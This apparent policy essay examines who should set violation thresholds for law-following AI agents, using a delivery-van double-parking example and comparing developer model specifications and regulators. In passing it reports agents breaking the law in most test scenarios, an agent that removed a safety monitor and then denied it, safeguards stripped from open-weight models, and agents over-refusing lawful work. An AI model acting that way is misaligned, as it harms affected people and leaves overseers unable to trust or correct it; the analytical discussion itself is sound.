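# Who sets the violation thresholds for law-following AI agents

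## Why a law-following agent needs a threshold, and what setting one involves

An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. It can make purchases, file forms, write and run code, move money and send messages in someone's name. People who do this work sometimes break the law, and an agent can break it in the same ways, with the same effects. A law-following AI agent is designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

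Few people want a law-following AI agent to refuse over every technical infraction, so it needs a violation threshold that separates the legal violations it will tolerate from those it will refuse to take part in. The person or body that sets, interprets or changes this threshold is called the arbiter.

### The law-following AI proposal

Earlier scholars who considered building legal limits into machines mostly imagined programmers translating a handful of rules into code. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, starts instead from the ability of language models to read statutes and court decisions as written. It proposes that agents follow the law in general, and that the law require this at least where the stakes are high, above all in government. One legal obstacle is that the law imposes duties on persons, and an agent is not a person.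 In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare the bare demand that AI systems follow the law to a demand that cows follow it. They propose a new category, the "legal actor", which would bear legal duties without necessarily having rights.

The opposite of a law-following agent has been called an "AI henchman". A henchman is loyal to its principal (whoever gives it instructions) and breaks the law when that serves the principal and looks safe. It may still commit rather few violations, because it weighs the penalties, and fines and lawsuits cost the principal money. A law-following agent instead treats illegality itself as a reason to refuse.

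O'Keefe and colleagues want to keep the option of punishing the people behind a lawless agent, but they doubt that it is enough, especially in government, where immunity doctrines shield officials and the state from many suits. Punishing the agent itself is also difficult. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), companies may be reluctant to build in sanctions that cost them business, very capable agents may become impossible to disable, and an agent's motivations may differ so much from a person's that threats do not deter it.

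The proposal also rests on an argument about legitimacy. Developers, the companies that train the models agents run on, already choose those models' values. O'Keefe and colleagues recall the anger in early 2024 when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers of 1943. They argue that law has a better claim to constrain an agent than the opinions of a small group of employees, because elected legislatures pass it and independent courts interpret it. That is a good argument for following the law but a much weaker one for any particular threshold, since a legislature that bans double parking has not voted on how much double parking an agent should tolerate. If a developer alone sets the threshold, its own values again shape what the agent does.

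The four authors do not ask for perfect obedience. They rank central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) well above niche rules, and they are open to letting an agent run some legal risk. Their article ends with ten open questions, two of which amount to asking for a threshold. One is which laws an agent should follow. They write that refraining from murder matters far more than refraining from jaywalking, and that obedience to every law may be too burdensome. The other is how rigorously an agent should follow those laws, meaning when it may take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. They answer that "never" is probably wrong, at least for some laws. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan go slightly further and call perfect obedience to many laws likely suboptimal. They offer only a sketch of who should supply the standard, suggesting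 that Congress could write a specification into the funding for government agents.

### Why perfect compliance is doubtful

Much of the law's tolerance in everyday life comes from enforcement discretion, the freedom of police, prosecutors and agencies to leave a known violation unpunished. An officer who finds a van standing in a traffic lane can write a ticket, wave the driver on or walk past. Lawmakers rely on this discretion. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who observed in 1985 that officials adopt broad rules because such rules are easy to draft and administer, without expecting them to be fully enforced. The conduct is still illegal, and an officer who overlooks it one day can punish it the next. But an agent that follows the rule literally never commits the violation that an officer might have overlooked.

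This worry came up at a workshop of more than forty scholars that the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, held in Cambridge in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) liken automated compliance to perfect enforcement, which they note people chafe at even when they approve of the law. As examples, their notes cite AI cameras in Devon and Cornwall that caught 590 people without seatbelts, and a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it had issued millions in fines.

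The workshop's main example was data protection. If authorities enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, by automatically monitoring the whole internet instead of pursuing a few selected cases, they would start applying rules they now rarely enforce, even where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement.

Something close to this happened in Austria in 2022. That January, a regional court in Munich held that a website breaks the GDPR if it loads fonts from Google's servers without the visitor's consent, because, as KPMG Law explains, this sends the visitor's IP address to Google in the United States. An Austrian lawyer with a single client began using automated tools to find such websites and threaten their operators with lawsuits. By late August, three waves of letters had reached several hundred recipients, including pharmacies,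 doctors and newspapers, according to *Schadenersatzforderung wegen Google Fonts* (2022), a presentation by the Austrian Economic Chamber (WKO). In *Automated Private Enforcement*, Merane and Stremitzer tracked 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries over two years and compared the change in compliance in Austria with the change elsewhere. Max Planck Law's summary of the same title reports that alleged non-compliance in Austria halved within three months, falling by 22.7 percentage points.

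The parallel is loose, because the letters were threats sent after the fact and no agent refused anything. But the case shows that the rule went unenforced because each claim was worth too little to pursue, and that enforcement began when pursuing a claim came to cost almost nothing. An agent that builds websites and treats the Munich ruling as binding would have the same effect without any letters. That effect may not be bad, since a site can store the fonts on its own server, which makes it somewhat slower but gives visitors a little more privacy.

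A lack of enforcement also doesn't always mean that society has decided to tolerate violations. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) attributes poor compliance in the automated auctions that use personal data to sell advertising space largely to a lack of enforcement. The GDPR applies to countless situations, the same authorities must oversee many sectors, and some companies may have judged that the profits from breaking the law were worth the small risk. An arbiter who set an agent's threshold to match today's enforcement rates would make permanent a tolerance that nobody chose on its merits.

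Another objection to perfect compliance is that law needs some violations in order to change. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, argues this by analogy with evolution, since breaches sometimes reveal that a rule is no longer fair. Technology that makes a breach impossible removes that signal. It also lets whoever designs the technology set the norm, bypassing legislators and sometimes courts. *The Value of Breaking the Law*, on Schneier on Security, gives an example that fits the argument. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage when many residents could remember the sodomy laws, in force until 2001, that had made homosexuality effectively illegal. If the police had caught every offender, it is hard to see how the reform would have found its supporters.

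This objection is somewhat weaker for agents. A speed bump stops the driver from speeding, but an agent that refuses only withdraws its help, so its principal can still break the law without it. That becomes harder as people come to rely on agents for most of their work. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to use law in designing AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) agree with Custers on the main point. Law already excuses some minor infractions, for example through necessity defences, and they regard the possibility of resisting law as one of its strengths.

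None of this supports leniency for every law. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) reviews the standard objections to perfect enforcement, including that it would have kept Rosa Parks from the front of the bus. It then raises the question of whether anyone who could prevent all murders would decline to do so. Probably no one would, which suggests that tolerance should depend on the law.

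### Five settings

Setting a threshold involves several decisions, and different people may make them. Kolt and colleagues list five design decisions for an AI system that is meant to comply with law: the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation, the level of assurance, and the mechanism of enforcement. Their table doesn't include the seriousness of a violation because it covers compliance in general, not tolerated breaches. A threshold needs slightly different settings: which laws it covers, how likely and how serious a violation must be to trigger it, whose reading of the law counts, and what the agent does when the threshold is reached.

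A hypothetical delivery company has 1,000 vans with human drivers and a routing agent that plans each day's stops. Many streets have no free kerb space, so the agent can meet the schedule only by planning stops where the driver double-parks, which blocks a traffic lane for about three minutes and breaks local law.

Coverage is the bluntest setting, because an agent has unlimited tolerance for violations of any law left off the list. If the arbiter covers criminal law and safety rules but not municipal parking rules, nobody has to defend an answer to the double-parking question. Coverage also includes the choice of jurisdiction. Kolt and colleagues mention where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is located, and where the affected people live. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to choose among these.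 The answer is easy for a van in a street but not for an agent that buys advertising in twelve countries.

Likelihood matters because the agent often cannot know whether an act is unlawful. If it stops at the slightest doubt, it will refuse much lawful work. O'Keefe and colleagues give a severe example from their workshop's session on weapons, in which a system wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and endangers the allies who depend on it. But an agent that tolerates more doubt will commit more actual violations.

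A carefully chosen threshold addresses doubt about what the law requires, but not doubt about whether the agent will comply. In May 2026, Aithos Research Foundation's *Aithos LARA* reported tests of twelve models in ten scenarios where breaking European AI or privacy law helped them reach a goal. The best model broke the law 46 percent of the time and the worst 90 percent. These are not rates for everyday work, because the scenarios were designed to put pressure on the models, which have since been superseded. But they show how far an agent's conduct can depart from any threshold its arbiter has in mind. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, which covers the same tests, reports that models mostly went ahead even with actions that their developers' usage policies prohibited.

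Setting a threshold requires a way to measure how serious a violation is. Fines are the obvious measure because they are public and easy to compare, but an agent that relies on them has started to weigh the penalty against the gain from breaking the law. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules* (2026), which tested agents on environmental rules in procurement, supports this concern. It found that stating a financial penalty can turn a categorical duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favours violation. Harm to other people is a better measure, but somebody has to estimate it, and those estimates are easier to dispute than a schedule of fines.

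The fourth setting is whose reading of the law counts, because whoever supplies the reading can change the threshold without changing any of its numbers. Suppose the parking rule forbids stopping in a traffic lane "except when necessary". A driver with a heavy parcel and a resident stuck behind the van will disagree about whether stopping there is necessary when the nearest free kerb is 200 metres away. The participants in Cambridge asked whether an agent should be a textualist, who goes by the words, or a purposivist, who goes by the aim behind them. They also asked how it should handle rules that divide benefits between, say, consumers and companies. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent predict how a court would rule, and they ask whether a president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch would extend to the government's agents.

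The last part of setting a threshold is deciding what the agent does when it reaches it. The agent can refuse, ask a human, or proceed and log what it did. Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, sometimes obliges a human agent to seek clarification, but asking can take a lot of staff time. If the routing agent asked about each of 20,000 double-parked stops a day and each answer took 30 seconds, the company would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts just to answer. O'Keefe and colleagues argue more generally that an agent loses much of its value if it must consult a lawyer at every legal question. Logging takes little effort and gives an outsider something to inspect later, but it also creates a record of knowing violations, which gives a company a reason to leave details out of the log.

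### A simple decision rule

The settings fit together in a short rule. The agent never acts against a protected law. For every other law, it acts only if the probability of a violation multiplied by its seriousness is at or below a cutoff:

p × s ≤ c

Here p is the probability that the act is unlawful, not that anyone notices, s is the act's seriousness, measured by harm rather than the expected fine, and c is the cutoff. The rule is an illustration, chosen because it makes the decisions easy to see. The probabilities, seriousness scores (from 0 to 100) and cutoff of 5 in the table below are invented.

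| Planned act | Probability (p) | Seriousness (s) | p × s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-park for three minutes | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | Proceed |
| Give customers' addresses to a subcontractor under an unclear privacy rule | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Proceed |
| The same, after a regulator publishes a stricter reading | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Stop |
| Send out a van with an overdue brake inspection | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | Stop |
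| Falsify the drivers' working-hours records | Not multiplied | Protected law | None | Stop |

The second and third rows describe the same act. Only the authoritative reading changed, and the agent's behaviour changed with it.

Multiplying probability by severity can give a certain trifle and a remote disaster the same weight. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a violation scored at 100 comes to 1, the same as a certain parking violation scored at 1. The protected list exists to keep the gravest violations out of this trade-off. But almost any act carries some minute chance of breaking a protected law, and an agent that stopped at every such chance would do nothing at all. "Never" therefore has to mean something like "never when the probability exceeds one in a thousand", and the arbiter has to pick that number as well.

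### One van and six million stops

A double-parked stop scores 1 point, well below the cutoff of 5, so it is allowed, and most people would agree with that result. But a thousand vans that each make 20 such stops a day, 300 days a year, would make 6 million stops a year. At three minutes each, those stops would block traffic lanes for 300,000 hours.

The cutoff per act does not account for this, because it treats the six-millionth stop the same as the first. Suppose the arbiter instead sets a cutoff on the total, allowing the company 1 million points a year, equivalent to 50,000 hours of blocked lanes. The agent may then plan one stop in six as a double-parked stop, or a little over three per van per day. For the other 5 million, it must find another solution, such as a longer walk for the driver, a delivery at night, a smaller vehicle or a later date. It must also choose which customers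 get the better service of a convenient stop, and the company might settle that choice in favour of those who pay most.

An agent can apply the first cutoff by looking at a single stop, but to apply the second it needs a running count across the fleet. Even with that count, six companies that each stay within their own allowance may still jam the same street, and one company can multiply its allowance by splitting into subsidiaries. The city could set a limit for the whole street, but it does not run the agents and may not know what they plan.

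Even a cutoff per act depends on what counts as an act. If a van makes 20 stops a day and the agent evaluates each one separately, every stop scores 1 and passes, but if it evaluates the whole day's route, the route scores 20 and fails. A developer or deployer could therefore reverse the outcome by changing the unit, even if the law, the cutoff and conditions on the street stayed the same.

It would be unfair to blame the agent for all 300,000 hours, since a thousand human drivers on the same schedule might park just as badly. But each driver decides separately, and an officer who objects to a decision deals with one van. The routing agent replaces those decisions with a single policy, which a particular person chose and others could contest if they knew about it. The makers and regulators of driverless cars have already faced the same problem in traffic law.

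### Who could decide, and how to judge them

If nobody sets a threshold, training will still produce one. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a model that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, and therefore refuses a man a request it would grant to a woman. This agent applies an unequal and possibly illegal threshold that nobody decided on.

Several bodies could set the threshold. A developer can write it into its model specification, the written statement of how its models should behave. Regulators can announce in advance which violations they will tolerate. The deployer, meaning the firm or government body that uses the agent, can leave the decision to its compliance officers, who know the business and its risks. Courts can rule on what agents have already done, and government legal offices can interpret the law for agencies that use agents. Outside verifiers can test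 agents against a standard and certify them. Several of these bodies will usually act at once. In the delivery company's case, the developer may have decided that minor traffic offences are tolerable, the company may have chosen the unit of evaluation, and a court may later reject both choices.

Legitimacy is one of three tests for comparing the possible arbiters. It means the arbiter's right to decide, judged by its mandate, its procedure and the say of those affected. Kolt and colleagues contrast lawmaking, in which members of the public can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, with company specifications, which rarely involve the public meaningfully. They describe the democratic process at its best, and plenty of real rulemaking falls short. Still, a city council that sets the allowance for double parking has a mandate from the people delayed by double-parked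 vans, while the delivery company has none.

Accountability is the arbiter's duty to explain its decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Publishing a threshold does not fulfill this duty if no reader can act on it. The duty matters more for agents than for human officials because an arbiter with eccentric views can change the conduct of every agent that follows its reading, while a parking officer with such views affects only one district. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this danger even for a single judge acting in good faith.

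Capture happens when those a rule is meant to constrain control the rule or its enforcement. The delivery company is a clear example if it sets the threshold, because it saves money on every tolerated stop while other road users bear the delay. Letting someone else decide reduces the company's influence but does not end it, because the company holds the route data. A council or regulator will probably have to ask the company how many stops really need double parking.

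## AI developers: thresholds written into model specifications

A delivery company that buys a routing agent also gets a violation threshold, because the developer has already trained the underlying model to refuse some requests and accept others. The company can adjust that behavior only within limits the developer chose. Several developers now publish their model specifications, including OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and a draft code of conduct that Microsoft released in September 2026.

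OpenAI has reworded the legal clause in its model specification several times since 2024, which shows how a developer can change a violation threshold without mentioning one.

### One legal clause in three wordings

OpenAI wrote in the first draft of its Model Spec, which accompanied *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), that its model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that this was stricter than American law. The objection has some merit, since a columnist who recommends jaywalking promotes illegal activity but commits no offence.

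In February 2025 OpenAI narrowed the clause, dropping the ban on promoting or facilitating illegal activity but keeping the ban on engaging in it, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out. By October 2025 OpenAI had changed the wording again. Under that month's *Model Spec* (2025), the model "should operate within applicable legal constraints", including local law where OpenAI offers a local version of its models.

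These differences matter to the delivery company because its routing agent only plans the stop, and a human driver commits the offence. Under the 2024 wording, a plan that relies on double parking facilitates illegal activity, so the agent should refuse. Under the February 2025 wording, the agent could reason that it does nothing illegal itself. Under the October 2025 wording, the answer depends on whether parking law constrains a planner at all, and a city's parking code normally applies to drivers and vehicle owners. The same stop could therefore get different answers even though the parking law hadn't changed. Because the wording influences the agent through training, the changes may have had less effect in practice than on paper.

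OpenAI published the latest revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the previous version and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. The description of the rules that nobody can override now puts more stress on "violating applicable laws" and on exposing private information, and less on physical harm. OpenAI also added a note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the act or taking an indirect route. This note may matter more than the wording on applicable laws for an agent that plans offences other people commit.

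### What the clause leaves open

The October 2025 clause did not distinguish minor offences, such as illegal parking, from serious ones, such as fraud. It mentioned that legal constraints may depend on where the deployer and the user are located, but it gave no instruction for acts whose legality is disputed. Most of its text concerned speech. For example, if local law requires the model to leave something out of an answer, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. That rule is useful for a chatbot in a country with censorship, but it gives an agent very little guidance on whether to park illegally when no legal space is free.

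Examples elsewhere in the document fill part of the gap. In one, a user who wants an insurance claim approved faster asks how to copy a doctor's signature. The model should decline and offer help with an appeal, because the goal is lawful but copying the signature is not. In another, a user types only "legal insider trading". OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions and explain the lawful kind, in which company insiders trade their own firm's shares under the regulator's rules. This is a lenient rule for cases where the user's intent is unclear, but neither example helps when it is unclear what the law requires.

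OpenAI was clearer about how the model should respond to a violation. The model may refuse, ask or warn, but it must not become "an enforcer of laws or morality", which rules out reporting its user to the police. OpenAI itself monitors use of its models automatically and, after human review, may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement.

The document also ranked some laws above others. OpenAI gave copyright and privacy their own sections at the highest level of authority, along with a ban on detailed instructions for illicit activities. The general legal clause, which has to cover all other laws, including tax, employment and traffic law, stood one level lower. This may be because a chatbot can infringe copyright or expose personal data in almost any conversation, and because the lower level lets OpenAI adapt the clause to each country. The ranking may also reflect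 OpenAI's own legal risk, since rights holders can sue the company but a resident blocked by a double-parked van almost certainly can't.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how blunt such a limit can be. A deployer authorises a library assistant to give readers any book in full. When a reader asks for a children's story, the model should refuse and offer a summary. The example doesn't mention whether the library holds a licence that allows this. An arbiter that wants to avoid lawsuits can easily set a threshold that forbids what the law permits.

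OpenAI also leaves its models some room to disobey the law. It ties the legal clause to red lines, including a ban on using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and a model may refuse to follow a local law that conflicts with them. This means that a company decides which laws its models may disobey, though few people would object when the law orders persecution.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The January 2026 version lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh, and reserves absolute bans for a few extreme acts, such as helping to create biological weapons. Claude must therefore judge minor infractions for itself. This suits cases like double parking, where a sensible employee would also use judgment, but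 outsiders cannot look up the resulting threshold, and it is hard to prove that an agent has departed from it.

OpenAI may be moving somewhat in the same direction. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz thinks that, if anything, the two documents have become less alike, partly because OpenAI removed passages about kindness and love of humanity. The practical difference for minor infractions is probably small, since a very general clause also leaves the decision to the model.

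Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that it has 37 pages and is to guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the code separates defensive security research from the capability to carry out attacks. Under computer crime law, legality usually depends on whether the system's owner gave permission. A security firm that attacks a client's network at the client's request acts lawfully, while a researcher who probes a stranger's network for defensive reasons may not. A developer's threshold can therefore be stricter than the law in some places and looser in others.

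Usage policies are a different kind of document, although people often mention them together with specifications. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids users to "violate applicable law or regulations". SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the Grok models, forbids customers to operate in a regulated industry without following that industry's rules, and gives unlawful securities trading as an example. Both policies bind the customer. If the delivery company's agent plans a thousand illegal stops, the company has broken its promise and the developer can close the company's account. The policy does not stop the agent, and it lets the developer blame the company.

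### From the text to the agent

A specification affects an agent only through training. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document, then adds further layers of instructions, each with a different author. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays the company's account that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, business customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI calls these business customers "developers", which is confusing because in the delivery example OpenAI would be the developer and the delivery company the deployer.

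The table follows the order of authority in the 2025 version.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who learns of a change | Effect on legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | OpenAI | Anyone who reads the published text, which omits some detail | Sets the general clause and the special rules for copyright and privacy |
| Training | OpenAI | Customers, mostly by noticing that the model behaves differently | Decides how far the model follows the text |
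| System message | OpenAI | Possibly nobody outside the company | Can vary the general legal clause |
| Deployer's instructions | The deployer | The deployer's staff; users usually don't see them | Can tighten limits, but not lift them |
| User's instructions | The person giving the task | That person | Can tighten limits further |
| Usage policy | OpenAI | Customers | Binds the customer only |

The system message, a text that OpenAI can insert before a conversation begins, is the least visible of these layers. OpenAI acknowledges that deployers may not know one exists. Until September 2025, the company gave system messages the same rank as its highest rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it then created a separate top level that no message can override. By October, the general legal clause was just below that level, where a system message can change it. Neither the September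 nor the October release note mentions the clause.

For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises to tell people when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour through system messages or because of local law. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it, and a routing agent would almost certainly be one of those companies' products.

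Deployers have a lot of freedom within the fixed limits. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the level that is easiest to override, to avoid being paternalistic. A deployer can change the agent's tone, confine it to certain topics or forbid things the law allows. The delivery company could instruct its agent never to plan a stop in a traffic lane, and the agent should obey.

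For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on a scope of autonomy that records which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend, when it must finish and when it must ask. Each scope has a shutdown timer, and any other agents that help with the task must work within the same scope. The suggested record has no field for legal risk, although a deployer could describe its tolerance in the free-text field. The agent may not hack or deceive unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it. This exception lets security firms do their work, but it also lets a customer's authorisation change the threshold for a few dangerous activities.

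The October 2026 revision gave users control over another limit. The earlier Spec required an agent to keep side effects small, including effects on people who are not its users, and nobody could override this. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI now lets users switch the requirement off. Mowshowitz also consulted Anthropic's model Opus, whose answer was that this changed little because users could already do much the same. Even so, the earlier rule covered effects on outsiders such as a blocked traffic lane.

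A change to the text doesn't reach every agent at once. OpenAI tells each model to follow the version of the Spec it was trained on and to ignore earlier and later ones. Older models also stay in use. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept them available to businesses that build on them, according to its release notes. Two delivery companies could therefore run agents from the same developer on the same street under different versions of the legal clause, perhaps without either company knowing.

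### How well written limits hold

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same admission in the company's announcement a year later. OpenAI is now testing new ways to train its values into the models.

*SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models from six developers complied with more than 100 statements about how those models should behave. A program wrote prompts to test each statement, adapting them as it went, and the developer's own models then judged whether the answers complied. Compliance gaps reached 20 percent.

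That test was lenient in one respect, because a model that judges its own developer's products may share their blind spots and so should rate them well. But some of the gap may come from differences in interpretation rather than disobedience. The model that answers a prompt and the model that judges the answer may read the same sentence differently, as two careful lawyers might with a clause as general as "operate within applicable legal constraints".

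*SpecEval* examined many kinds of behaviour set out in model specifications, mostly in conversation, and only a small part concerned law. Comparing its figure with the best model's 46 percent in the Aithos tests therefore does not show that models obey their developers better than legislators. Agents seem likely to follow a written limit less reliably when it gets in the way of finishing a task.

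Constantin reports that in October 2026, a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A single incident doesn't show how often agents do such things, but this one happened even though OpenAI had strong reason to protect its own monitoring. Developers have much less at stake in whether their agents obey a city's parking rules.

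Even a high compliance rate leaves many violations across a fleet. If the developer had forbidden all 20,000 daily double-parked stops and the routing agent obeyed 99 percent of the time, 200 stops would still block a lane every day.

### Why leave it to developers?

The best reason for developers to set the thresholds is their control over the model. A regulator can publish a threshold and a deployer can write one into the agent's instructions, but only the developer can train it into the model, where the people who give the agent orders cannot change it. If the delivery company's manager wants the agent to falsify drivers' working-hours records, the manager can delete a limit in the company's own instructions but not one in the developer's top-level rules.

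Developers can also revise their specifications quickly. OpenAI announced five revisions of its Spec between September 2025 and the end of October 2026. In August 2026, for instance, it clarified how its models should deal with teenagers and with false premises. Few legislatures amend a statute that often, and AI agents are changing fast enough that some statutory amendments would come too late. The advantage is limited because models already in use keep their old version, but a developer that discovers a bad threshold can still correct it in the next model.

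A developer can apply one rule to all its customers. If each delivery company chose its own threshold, a company that refused to double-park would lose business to one that allowed it. When both buy agents from the same developer and neither can loosen the limit, the careful company no longer has this disadvantage. Removing such disadvantages is much of what people want from regulation, and a developer can do it in several countries at once.

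Developers may also be the only candidates currently willing to set the thresholds. An agent needs a threshold as soon as it is deployed, and a city council unaware of routing agents won't set one.

### Private regulators

The same features make the arrangement troubling, because a company that writes a rule for thousands of businesses, changes it when it likes and enforces it inside their software is acting much like a regulator. The delivery company can't meaningfully negotiate the clause, and its drivers and their neighbours aren't parties to the contract.

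Under OpenAI's order of authority, instructions count if they come from OpenAI, the deployer or the user. The agent should treat text it finds while working, on a website or in a document, as information with no authority of its own. This is a sensible defence against fraudsters who plant instructions on web pages, but it also applies to a parking ordinance on a city's website. An ordinance that binds human drivers directly therefore constrains the agent only because OpenAI has included a clause about legal constraints, and only in the form that clause allows.

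OpenAI asks the model to consider the plausible goals of third parties when it interprets an instruction. A resident stuck behind the van is one such third party. The agent may guess what the resident wants, but the resident can't tell it anything.

One stated aim of the 2025 Spec was commercial: to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. This aim is legitimate and often helpful, since a company that fears lawsuits will try to keep its agents from causing them. But it gives the company little reason to prevent violations that never lead to a lawsuit or a headline. Three minutes of blocked traffic annoys perhaps a dozen people, none of whom will sue or even learn which company's model planned the stop. A threshold based on the developer's legal and reputational risk will therefore be lax where harm is spread thinly, even if it is strict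 where victims are organised.

Social media companies have long been in a similar position. They write rules about what people may post, apply them to more users than any country has citizens, and reverse themselves under pressure. Meta eventually set up an Oversight Board, which hears appeals about individual posts. Such an appeal needs an identifiable decision, such as the deletion of a post, and a tolerated violation doesn't provide one. A resident who sees an illegally parked van can't tell that an AI agent chose the spot, let alone that a clause written by the agent's developer permitted the choice.

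Kolt and colleagues complain that the public has little say in company specifications. A developer's promise to follow the law only partly answers them, because a legislature made the rules but the developer chooses which ones to enforce, and it answers to nobody for leaving the others unenforced.

### Competition, publication and public input

One defence of letting developers set the thresholds is that customers can leave. OpenAI uses this reasoning in its Spec, which gives business customers wide latitude and relies on competition to discourage them from restricting their own users too much. Similarly, a developer whose model refuses too much lawful work could lose customers to one whose model doesn't.

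That checks excessive caution but does very little about excessive tolerance, because the people harmed by a tolerated violation are usually not the ones choosing the model. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes an extreme example, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration. The company takes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai, removes many of its safeguards, and advertises the result as AI that "doesn't say no".

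Some buyers want strict agents. A bank that could lose its licence has good reason to pay for an agent that refuses too often, whereas a delivery company risks parking tickets, which it may already treat as a cost of doing business. Competition would probably produce both strict and lenient agents, with deployers choosing between them based on the penalties they face.

Products like Abliteration's also weaken the argument from control. A developer can stop deployers from changing a threshold only while it runs the model itself. Once the parameters are public, a capable customer can remove the threshold or buy a model from someone who has removed it.

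Publication is a better defence. Mowshowitz published a detailed comparison of the October 2026 Spec with its predecessor within five days, which made the weaker rule on side effects easy to find. OpenAI has placed the Spec in the public domain, so anyone can copy it, test models against it or base a stricter one on it. *SpecEval* depended on developers making their specifications public.

Readers can see only part of the rules, though. OpenAI notes that the public text may omit some detail, and readers generally cannot see system messages. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post about every later update. It has since described several updates in its release notes, which people mostly read for news about ChatGPT features.

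Readers can object to OpenAI's model specification, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer. Mowshowitz complained that the 2024 clause went beyond American law, and nine months later OpenAI narrowed it. The complaint may have contributed, or OpenAI's lawyers may have reached the same view by themselves. It is hard to tell, since the company wasn't obliged to explain the change. People who would have preferred the broader clause also had no occasion to argue for it.

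Developers have also asked for the public's views. OpenAI took comments for two weeks after the first draft of its Model Spec in 2024. It credits some improvements in the September 2025 version to a process it calls Collective Alignment, which gathers public input on how models should behave. With the October 2026 revision, the company asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape".

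These exercises can catch mistakes that a small group of employees would miss. But in October 2026 OpenAI asked the question after it had published the new text. OpenAI also decides whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to use. An American agency that makes a binding rule must normally publish a proposal first and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored them. A developer could bind itself to a similar process by publishing proposed changes to its legal clause a month ahead, inviting comments from those affected, such as city transport departments, and answering the main objections in writing. This would not give the developer a mandate, but it would make the decision much easier to challenge.

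### The developer's answer to double parking

Developers are unlikely to write a rule about double parking. If a developer published a rule allowing it, a cyclist who fell while swerving around a double-parked van could cite that rule in a lawsuit, while a ban would annoy the developer's delivery-company customers. The general legal clause avoids both problems, so the developer would probably keep it unchanged and let the threshold emerge from training.

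The agent would then plan lawful stops where it could. Where no legal kerb space was free, it would warn the company and perhaps suggest delivering at another time of day. If the company explicitly ordered it to plan double-parked stops, it might well refuse, because a deployer can't override the legal clause.

A delivery company can cause illegal parking without explicitly telling the agent to plan for it. It can give the agent a list of addresses, allow three minutes for each, and add that drivers are responsible for parking legally. The agent plans a stop at the customer's door, the driver double-parks because there is nowhere else to go, and the agent's log contains no violation. OpenAI's new note against delegation and indirect action could close this loophole if OpenAI trained its models to treat a human driver as a delegate. The agent would then have to check whether anyone could keep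 its schedule without breaking the law. It would need data on kerb space, and the delivery company paying for the agent would often dislike the answer.

Under the rule p × s ≤ c, the developer would in effect set a cutoff that allows any single stop scored at 1 and puts no limit on the total, so all six million stops would pass. The developer has no reason to add up a whole fleet's stops, and the drivers stuck behind the vans don't know the developer exists.

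## Regulators: advisory opinions, no-action letters, safe harbors and sandboxes

A city's transport department has a reason to add up double-parked stops, because it hears from the drivers and bus passengers stuck behind the vans. It could also tell delivery companies in advance which stops it will accept. American agencies have given other industries this kind of advance guidance for decades, usually by answering letters.

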